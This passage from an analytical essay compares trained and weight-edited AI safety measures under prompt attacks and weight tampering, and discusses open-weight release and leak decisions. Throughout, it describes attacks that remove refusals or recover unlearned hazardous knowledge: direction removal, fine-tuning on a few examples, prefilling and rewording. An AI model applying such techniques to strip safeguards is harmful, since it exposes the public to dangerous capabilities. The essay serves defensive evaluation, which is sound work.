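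The eight methods form 28 pairs. Between input and tampering attacks, 16 pairs reverse their order, 11 keep it, and one ties under tampering. But many of the differences are small. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard error of 1.3 percentage points for accuracies on the same test, which implies a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points on the difference between two models. Only 12 pairs differ by at least four points under both kinds of attack, and nine of these keep their order. The three that reverse all involve RMU, which did worse than GradDiff, rerouting and RepNoise under input attacks and better than all three under tampering.

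The case for a reversal therefore depends heavily on RMU's tampering score of 0.57, which may be too low because the tampering attacks didn't include direction removal. Łucki et al. (2025), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the hazardous capability from models treated with RMU, either by removing directions from the activations or by fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples. If a better attack raised RMU's score to 0.68, for instance, the three clear reversals would disappear and the rank correlation would become 0.08.

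The correlation also depends on how the methods are scored. Their accuracies ranged from 0.24 to 0.32 before any attack, so part of their order after the input attacks was already present. Ranking them by how much each attack raised accuracy gives a correlation of about 0.3 instead of −0.16. Final accuracy better reflects what an attacker obtains, but a correlation whose sign depends on the choice of score can't support a strong claim.

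The ranking also becomes less informative as scores approach the untouched model's. After the best tampering attack, six of the eight methods ended between 0.64 and 0.71, close to the untouched model's 0.70. A single step of fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 25 points on six of the methods. Once an attack has undone nearly everything, the remaining differences in rank are mostly noise, and it would be more accurate to call the six methods near 0.70 tied.

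The input attacks don't all represent prompt-only access either. Two of the five are gradient-based searches, which need access to the weights, and a third needs next-word probabilities. Che and colleagues found the two gradient-based attacks the most effective of the five, so many scores in the input column probably describe an attacker who has the weights but changes only the prompt. To test prompt-only access, a tester would have to rank the methods again using the best of the remaining attacks. The attack budgets are also unequal, because the tampering column takes the best of more attempts, including nine fine-tuning runs.

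### What the data say about weight edits

Seven of the eight methods are trained measures, so even a firm correlation would mainly describe how trained measures compare with one another. PB&J is the closest to a weight edit. It finds projections of the activations that damage the model's performance on hazardous text the most and its outputs on ordinary text the least. In these experiments, it added one projection in each of eight rounds, in four layers.

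Direction removal and PB&J both use projections, but direction removal bases them on a difference between averages, while PB&J selects them by their effect on the model's output. Che and colleagues describe this selection as learning and list PB&J among the methods that use full fine-tuning. The safest classification for PB&J is a hybrid of training and weight editing.

Rerouting is a good trained method to compare with PB&J because the two models had similar general ability, with MMLU scores of 0.61 and 0.63. PB&J was 4 points worse after input attacks and 2 points better after tampering. The 2-point lead is within the margin of error, so the ranking may not have reversed. PB&J was also 5 points worse before any attack, so input attacks narrowed the gap slightly. A tester who had matched the two models on hazardous knowledge beforehand might have seen no reversal.

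A newer method from McKinney and Thudi's group, K-FADE, shows how thin the line between training and calculation can be. Each step changes the weights by

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1} g$$

The gradient $g$ points towards weights that make hazardous text less likely. The matrix $G$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions on ordinary text are to each change in the weights, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (4, 4), and the sensitivities of the predictions on ordinary text to those weights are 1 and 4. Ignoring $\lambda$, the step is then proportional to (4, 1), so the second weight changes only a quarter as much as the first.

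K-FADE is closer to an edit than to training under the definition used here. Like training, it uses gradients computed on examples, but it takes only a few large steps (eight in the experiment below) and does not give the model desired answers to imitate.

Unlike most edited measures, K-FADE also has a published comparison with nearly matched trained measures. McKinney and colleagues compared it with public ELM and RMU versions of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model. The last column measures how far predictions on ordinary requests moved from the original model's, where 0 means no change.

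| Zephyr-7B | Hazardous biology (%) | MMLU (%) | Change on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 64.3 | 58.4 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 56.7 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 57.5 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 57.2 | 0.029 |

The three protected models score within a point of each other on both tests, but they fail on different topics. K-FADE produces gibberish when asked how a virus enters a cell, while ELM writes nonsense about simple computer programs. A tester could still run the same prompt and tampering attacks on all three, which would be a much better test than PB&J of whether an edit's rank changes with access.

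McKinney and colleagues tested whether a provider can restore K-FADE's effect after a customer fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning weakened the effect, but adding K-FADE's original weight change back to the tuned weights often restored it, and this worked consistently better than re-adding the changes from other methods. K-FADE was nearly tied with the other methods before an attack, but had an advantage in this setting. This is some evidence that access affects the ranking, although only a provider can make this repair.

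### Predicting prompt results from tampering results

Che and colleagues argue that tampering attacks can help predict how well a model will withstand new prompt-based attacks. This conclusion is more optimistic than a rank correlation near zero might suggest, but both can be right because their evidence is not about the ranking.

They first used principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that reproduce most of a large table. Their table had a row for each of 65 models and a column for each of 11 attacks. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation, so the attacks seem to exploit related weaknesses.

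If a single pattern explained everything, and every attack became more effective as that pattern grew stronger, all 11 attacks would rank the models identically. With two patterns, the ranking can reverse even if they explain everything. Suppose prompts exploit one weakness and fine-tuning exploits another. If measure A scores 1 on the weakness to prompts and 3 on the weakness to fine-tuning, while measure B scores 2 and 1, then A is better against prompts and B is better against fine-tuning. In the real data, the most important pattern separated the two harmful fine-tuning attacks from the other nine, so prompts and fine-tuning could rank measures differently.

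They also correlated the attacks' results across the 65 models. Correlations between input attacks were high, from 0.78 to 0.97. Those for tampering attacks varied more, but four tampering attacks tended to succeed on the same models as input attacks: disturbing the input embeddings, disturbing the activations, pruning (deleting less important weights), and fine-tuning on harmless text. Fine-tuning on harmful data was less closely correlated with input attacks. They gave less weight to models that had lost general ability, so GradDiff and TAR had little effect on the correlations.

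A correlation between the gains from prompts and tampering across checkpoints doesn't imply that the methods rank the same under both attacks. A checkpoint from early in unlearning has lost little knowledge, so no attack can restore much. Later checkpoints have more to restore, and both gains can rise for that reason alone. The invented figures below show how many points each attack adds to accuracy.

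| Stage of unlearning | Method A, prompts | Method A, tampering | Method B, prompts | Method B, tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Middle | 5 | 27 | 7 | 23 |
| Late | 9 | 42 | 12 | 38 |

The correlation between the gains from prompts and from tampering is 0.90 across the six checkpoints, even though method A is better against prompts and method B is better against tampering at every stage. Che and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints aren't independent and decline to use the p-values for formal tests. To check the rankings in their data, a tester could calculate the correlation separately at each stage, with one checkpoint per method, though each calculation would again have only eight points.

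One of their analyses guards against part of this problem. They fitted a linear model to predict the most successful input attack from a few other attacks, leaving out all checkpoints from one unlearning method at a time, so the test resembles judging an unfamiliar method. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of how well input attacks worked on average. They seem to add a modest amount of information about the worst case, provided that the tester has also run some prompt attacks.

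The prediction doesn't extend readily to a different task. The team compared tampering results on WMDP-Bio with performance on a separate biology evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. After controlling for the models' WMDP-Bio scores, they found that most of the relationships were weak, except those for pruning and harmless fine-tuning.

### A bound on the failure rate

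Fine-tuning was more useful as an upper bound on the success of input attacks. Che and colleagues compared the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks with the best input attack on each of the 65 models, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 64. Compared with a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which the researchers building the defences hadn't seen, it did at least as well on 60.

These counts come from eight methods and one base model, so they are weaker evidence than 65 independent successes would be. For someone testing a new kind of edit, the relevant sample size is closer to eight. The bound also failed on the untouched chat model, where the best input attack reached 0.75 and the best tampering attack reached 0.71.

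Even an upper bound that always held wouldn't preserve the ranking, as with the invented measures earlier. Rerouting had a higher upper bound than RMU (0.66 against 0.57, where lower is better) but did better under input attacks (0.28 against 0.34).

The bound can settle the ranking in one situation. Let $p$ be a measure's failure rate under prompts and $w$ its rate under tampering. If A fails less often under tampering than B does under prompts, then

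$$p_A \le w_A < p_B \le w_B$$

and A is better at both levels. Among the eight methods, only TAR meets this condition. Its accuracy after tampering was 0.36, lower than ELM's 0.38 and RMU+LAT's 0.39 after input attacks. Those gaps are within the margin of error, and TAR had ruined the model's conversation. For measures that keep a model useful, tampering pushes failure rates so high that the bound rarely decides anything about prompts. Its practical value is in capping a single measure's risk: if tampering succeeds on only 10% of requests, a developer has some reason to expect prompts to succeed on no more than that.

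### Refusal-trained models

The evidence on refusal is weaker. Che and colleagues attacked nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B, including the original chat model and versions with rerouting, latent adversarial training and TAR. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests, the ninth was uncensored, and none used a weight edit. Three patterns explained 96% of the variation in attack success, but three patterns will explain much of the variation in almost any table with nine rows.

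Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was the uncensored model, which had little refusal to remove. The researchers found no clear correlation between tampering and input attacks, but with so few models they couldn't have detected a moderate one.

They then tried Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. Tampering attacks tended to succeed on the same models as Cascade, but they didn't generally succeed more often. The upper bound therefore depended on which prompt attacks the researchers had tried. A proper upper bound for weight access has to include the strongest available prompt attack, used both alone and after tampering.

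The clearest sign that the ranking of refusal measures can reverse between attacks comes from Kuo and colleagues' small Qwen model. SEAM resisted direction removal better than TAR did on that model but was more vulnerable to prefilling, though both measures are trained.

### Later tests

A replication would have to attack the same models both by prompt and by tampering. Two later projects each cover half of this. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested the same eight unlearning methods with reworded biology questions. Their attacker could see the model's outputs and next-word probabilities but not its gradients, so this tests prompt-only access better than the earlier input attacks did.

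Rewording barely helped against PB&J, rerouting, RMU, GradDiff, TAR, RepNoise or RMU+LAT, although the models with the last four methods had lost some general ability. But one kind of rewording raised ELM's accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for Zephyr-7B without unlearning. ELM showed the same weakness on Llama 3 and Mistral models.

If this result replaced ELM's 0.38 in the input column, ELM would rank last there, as it already does under tampering, and the rank correlation would move from −0.16 to −0.05. The figures come from different base models, so this only checks how fragile the calculation is. More importantly, a single unusual prompt changed ELM's score by more than the gap between the best and worst methods under the original input attacks.

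Hossain and colleagues tested many tampering attacks but no prompt attacks, so their benchmark can't show whether a ranking changes with access. It does show that results can change even when access stays the same. They tuned Booster, a trained defence against harmful fine-tuning, on Qwen3-8B. Under a deliberately weakened fine-tuning attack, Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 for every configuration of Booster and the other defence in the experiment.

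A tester should therefore repeat the calculation with a weaker and a stronger attack at each access level before attributing a reversal to access. If the ranking also changes between the two attack strengths, access may not be the cause.

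## Using a result when a model is released, stolen or opened to fine-tuning

A comparison of two safety measures applies to the access that the tester gave the attacker, but access can change after the test. Access to Meta's Muse Spark changed twice in about six months. When it launched in April 2026, it was mainly a tool for Meta's own products, as Fortune (2026) reported. Version 1.1 was also open to outside developers through an API, which lets their programs send requests to the model. On October 15, Meta released the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026).

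Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, the company's assistant. That judgement didn't cover outside developers, and Meta published a new evaluation report with version 1.1. A tester who had compared two safety measures on the original version would have had to work out at each step which of the old results still applied.

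### Prompt results used to support a release

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated possible harm by measuring how frequently the model refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise this practice in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, citing the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. Such tests measure the model as released, but a determined attacker will retrain it first.

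Meta's reported testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not involve tampering attacks, as Che and colleagues note. This left the public with little evidence beyond prompt results about how modified copies would behave, though it doesn't prove that Meta treated prompt results as such evidence. Arditi and colleagues later showed how easily direction removal stops Llama-3 8B from refusing. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes a Financial Times test in which reporters did much the same to Llama 3.3 with free software and no specialist hardware.

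Before the release, Meta would have needed to run direction removal and harmful fine-tuning on the final model, tuning each attack to that model, to see how easily its refusals could be removed. It would also have needed to measure what the altered model could do, because a model that answers every dangerous question may still be safe to publish if it answers them all badly.

ROSI's good results on fixed prompts likewise can't support choosing it over a trained measure for a model with public weights.

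### Worst-case tests before a release

OpenAI ran a capability test of this kind before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers, Wallace and colleagues, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They altered one copy of the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0% and preserved its general ability. They trained other copies further in biology or cybersecurity to make them as capable as possible in those fields.

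The biology results show that a refusal rate can be misleading. The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The gain came partly from the model no longer refusing and partly from new ability. In cybersecurity, the released model had never refused the test tasks, and further training helped little.

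Wallace and colleagues compared the altered models with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. The biology model beat o3 on only one of four internal tests, by one point, and the cybersecurity model never beat it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even this training had not brought gpt-oss-120b to the High threshold. OpenAI then released the weights.

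This test can't rank trained and edited measures, because it starts from the assumption that the attacker will defeat whatever protects the model. The ranking matters to the decision to publish only if the model is dangerous without refusals. In that case, the developer needs a measure that survives a million-dollar attack. TAR, the trained measure that resisted fine-tuning best in Hossain and colleagues' tests, faced far cheaper attacks there.

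A worst-case estimate can also be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and simple tools, so a real attacker might do better. Attacks will improve after the release, while the published weights stay the same. Although gpt-oss added little to what existing open models could do, Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level through small increases.

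OpenAI reused the estimate two months later for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that label content according to a written policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) says the models were fine-tuned from gpt-oss without additional biological or cybersecurity data, so the company judged that the earlier work still applied. That seems reasonable for capability, since the earlier test had already removed the refusals and tried to add the dangerous skills. Refusal rates may not carry over, because even harmless training can weaken refusal. OpenAI tested the new models' safety in chat separately.

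Thinking Machines Lab followed a similar process for its open-weight model Inkling. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, external tests by four organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. For more capable models, it proposes widening access in stages, possibly including a monitored API and hosted fine-tuning, and moving to the next stage only when the evidence supports it. Staging gives testers time to gather results at each level before the developer takes the only irreversible step, publishing the weights.

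Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, and the model passed the company's own release criteria, according to Mint. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* adds that the training was meant to make the model harder to misuse without guardrails. But a model that resists misuse without guardrails may still fail once someone edits its weights. To find out whether the extra training helps against such edits, a tester would have to apply direction removal and fine-tuning to versions with and without it, then compare the results.

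### Tampering results used to reject a hosted measure

The opposite mistake is to reject a measure for a hosted model because it fails when attackers have the weights. Someone reading Che and colleagues' data on representation rerouting could easily make this mistake, because the best tampering attack undid almost all of the method's effect, while the best input attack undid almost none.

Che and colleagues also found that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning undid most of the unlearning methods they tested. That is a serious weakness in a published model, but a customer who can only send prompts can't fine-tune the model. They gave rerouting their highest overall score and don't reject it for hosted models.

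Before rejecting rerouting, a provider would need to run an adaptive prompt test on the exact version it plans to host. The attacker should get as many tries as the service allows, along with prefilling and next-word probabilities if customers have them. Results from existing prompt tests differ depending on what rerouting is meant to prevent. When Jang and colleagues reworded questions, they recovered little hazardous knowledge from rerouted models, whereas Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker got past rerouted refusals on every HarmBench request. The second prompt test gives a provider good reason not to rely on rerouting alone for refusal.

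Weight edits should also be judged by the access an attacker will have. An attacker with the weights could in theory cancel most of ROSI by removing the refusal direction, but that doesn't rule out using ROSI on a model whose weights stay private. To support that use, ROSI still needs to be tested against adaptive prompt attacks.

### Whether hosted models should face tampering tests

Che and colleagues argue that tampering tests are useful for hosted models too, because someone may leak the weights or the provider may open the model to fine-tuning. They also appeal to the engineering principle of designing buildings for loads several times larger than those expected in use.

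They also have a practical reason. No prompt test can cover every prompt, and in their experiments the tampering attacks needed less computation than the leading prompt attacks. A tampering test may therefore reveal a weakness that prompts could exploit but that nobody has yet found by prompting.

The building analogy is weaker than it looks because a heavier load is more of the same force, whereas removing a direction from the weights is more like taking bolts out of the frame. A better argument is that fine-tuning nearly always did at least as well as prompts in Che and colleagues' unlearning tests, so it gives a rough ceiling on what prompts can achieve. But they accept that the two kinds of attack may work through different mechanisms.

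A provider can reply that such tests penalise a measure for attacks the provider's users can't make. Choosing a measure because it resists tampering can also make the product worse. TAR, for example, reduces a model's general ability. If the weights never leave the company, customers get a less capable model with protection they didn't need.

How far this reply succeeds depends on the chance of a leak and on what would follow. Take the invented measures from the ranking calculation. The edited one fails in 5% of prompt attacks and 90% of attacks on the weights, and the trained one fails in 12% and 60%. Suppose that the service will face $N$ attempts, that the weights leak with probability $q$, and that a leaked copy would face $L$ attempts. The expected numbers of harmful answers are

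$$\text{edited: } 0.05N + 0.90\,qL \qquad\qquad \text{trained: } 0.12N + 0.60\,qL$$

The edited measure is better if

$$q < \frac{0.07}{0.30} \cdot \frac{N}{L} \approx 0.23\,\frac{N}{L}$$

If the service and the leaked copy would face equally many attempts, the edited measure is better unless the chance of a leak exceeds 23%. If the leaked copy would face ten times as many attempts, the trained measure is better once that chance exceeds 2.3%. The threshold is lower still if each harmful answer from a leaked copy does more damage than one from the service, which is plausible because nobody can monitor or ban the copy's users.

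A provider needs the 90% and the 60% for this calculation, and both come from tampering tests. That seems a sufficient reason to run such tests on hosted models. But ranking measures by those results alone would mean assuming that a leak is certain.

Wallace and colleagues used an easier way to estimate the worst case for a hosted model. In biology, they tested a version of o3 without refusals to approximate the most an attacker could get through prompts. This test shows how much harm a complete failure of refusal could do, but it can't help a provider choose between a trained and an edited refusal measure, because the worst case is the same for both.

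### Restricting weights and restricting fine-tuning

A model can also become less safe while its weights stay on the provider's servers. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that policies against publishing weights therefore miss the more fundamental problem. The fine-tuning attack with ten examples worked on Llama-2, whose weights are public. It also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which a ban on publishing weights would not have protected because attackers could reach it only through OpenAI's service.

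Gomes also sees a gap in the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant, and removing refusals takes too little computation to count. He would put more of the controls in computing hardware, for example by having chips keep verifiable records of training runs.

The main objection is that a provider can still monitor use, repair the model and withdraw it after an attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic recently banned accounts that had misused Claude, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. But once other people hold the weights, a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable", according to a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper covered in Help Net Security's *With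 open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

A provider can also stop offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI is now doing. Gomes writes that most commercial offerings allow fine-tuning, but the OpenAI and Anthropic models that still allow it are old.

Gomes is right that private weights don't protect a model from harmful fine-tuning if its provider sells fine-tuning. But his argument doesn't show that selling fine-tuning is as dangerous as publishing the weights. A provider can limit further damage by monitoring training data and banning customers, which a developer who has published the weights can't do. Monitoring can still miss harmful training data that looks harmless, and a banned customer keeps any answers already received.

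A comparison of safety measures therefore needs separate fine-tuning results with and without the provider's checks. The results with checks describe the current service, while those without apply if the weights might leak, because a thief won't run the checks.

### What to keep and what to test again

Attack results carry over only if the model and the attacker's options stay the same. If access widens, the old attack success rate is a lower bound, provided that the tester measured it without a filter. If access narrows, the old rate is a rough upper bound. In either case, the ranking of two safety measures may change, so a tester has to compare them again at the new level of access.

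The effect of a leak also depends on which copy of the model gets out. A developer may have kept a copy from before it added the safety measure. If a thief takes that copy, it makes no difference whether the measure was trained or edited. A stolen base model also lacks any measure that the provider adds only after a customer's fine-tuning.

Access can also narrow, as when a company downloads an open-weight model and offers it to customers who can only send prompts. The developer's results from prompt-based tests then apply only if the company runs the same file the developer tested. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise checking this with a cryptographic signature, because tests of behaviour can't establish which file someone is running. They also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance.

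In the table, "baseline scores" means over-refusal, general ability and refusal of harmful requests without an attack, all measured without a filter.

| Planned access | Change | Carries over | Gives only a bound | Gather again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | None | Adaptive prompt results for the same model and service | Tampering results, as a rough ceiling | Prompt results when the model, the filter or the known attacks change |
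| Prompt-only | Service adds prefilling or probabilities, or allows more tries | Baseline scores | Old prompt results, as a floor | Prompt attacks that use the new options |
| Prompt-only | Provider opens fine-tuning | Baseline scores of the untuned model | Unfiltered prompt results, as a floor | Both measures, applied before and after customer training, with harmless and harmful data |
| Prompt-only | Weights leak | Baseline scores, if the protected file leaks | Unfiltered prompt results, as a floor | Direction removal and fine-tuning, before any leak |
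| Prompt-only | Developer publishes the weights | Baseline scores, if the published file is the same | Unfiltered prompt results, as a floor | Direction removal, fine-tuning and worst-case capability training, all before publication |
| Fine-tuning | None | Results for the same training methods, checks and timing of the measure | Weight-access results, as a rough ceiling | Fine-tuning results when the provider changes its checks or methods |
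| Fine-tuning | Provider closes fine-tuning | Prompt results for the untuned model; earlier results for tuned models still in use | Fine-tuning results, as a rough ceiling for the untuned model | Adaptive prompt tests, if the tester ran only fine-tuning attacks |
| Fine-tuning | Weights leak, or customers may download them | Baseline scores of the file that gets out | Fine-tuning results with checks off, as a floor, if that file contains the measure | Direction removal and unrestricted fine-tuning |
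| Weight | None | Results for the same file and attacks | The strongest attack so far, as a floor for the worst case | Results against newer attacks |
| Weight | Developer publishes a fine-tuned successor | Worst-case capability estimate, if the new training adds no relevant skills | Harm possible with the original, as a floor, since it stays public | Baseline scores, prompt attacks and tampering attacks |
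| Weight | A company hosts a copy for prompt-only customers | Prompt results, if the file and settings are the same | Tampering results, as a rough ceiling | Prompt results, if the company has fine-tuned, merged or compressed the model |
| Weight | Developer withdraws the model | All results, for copies already downloaded | The strongest attack so far, as a floor for the worst case | Results against newer attacks |
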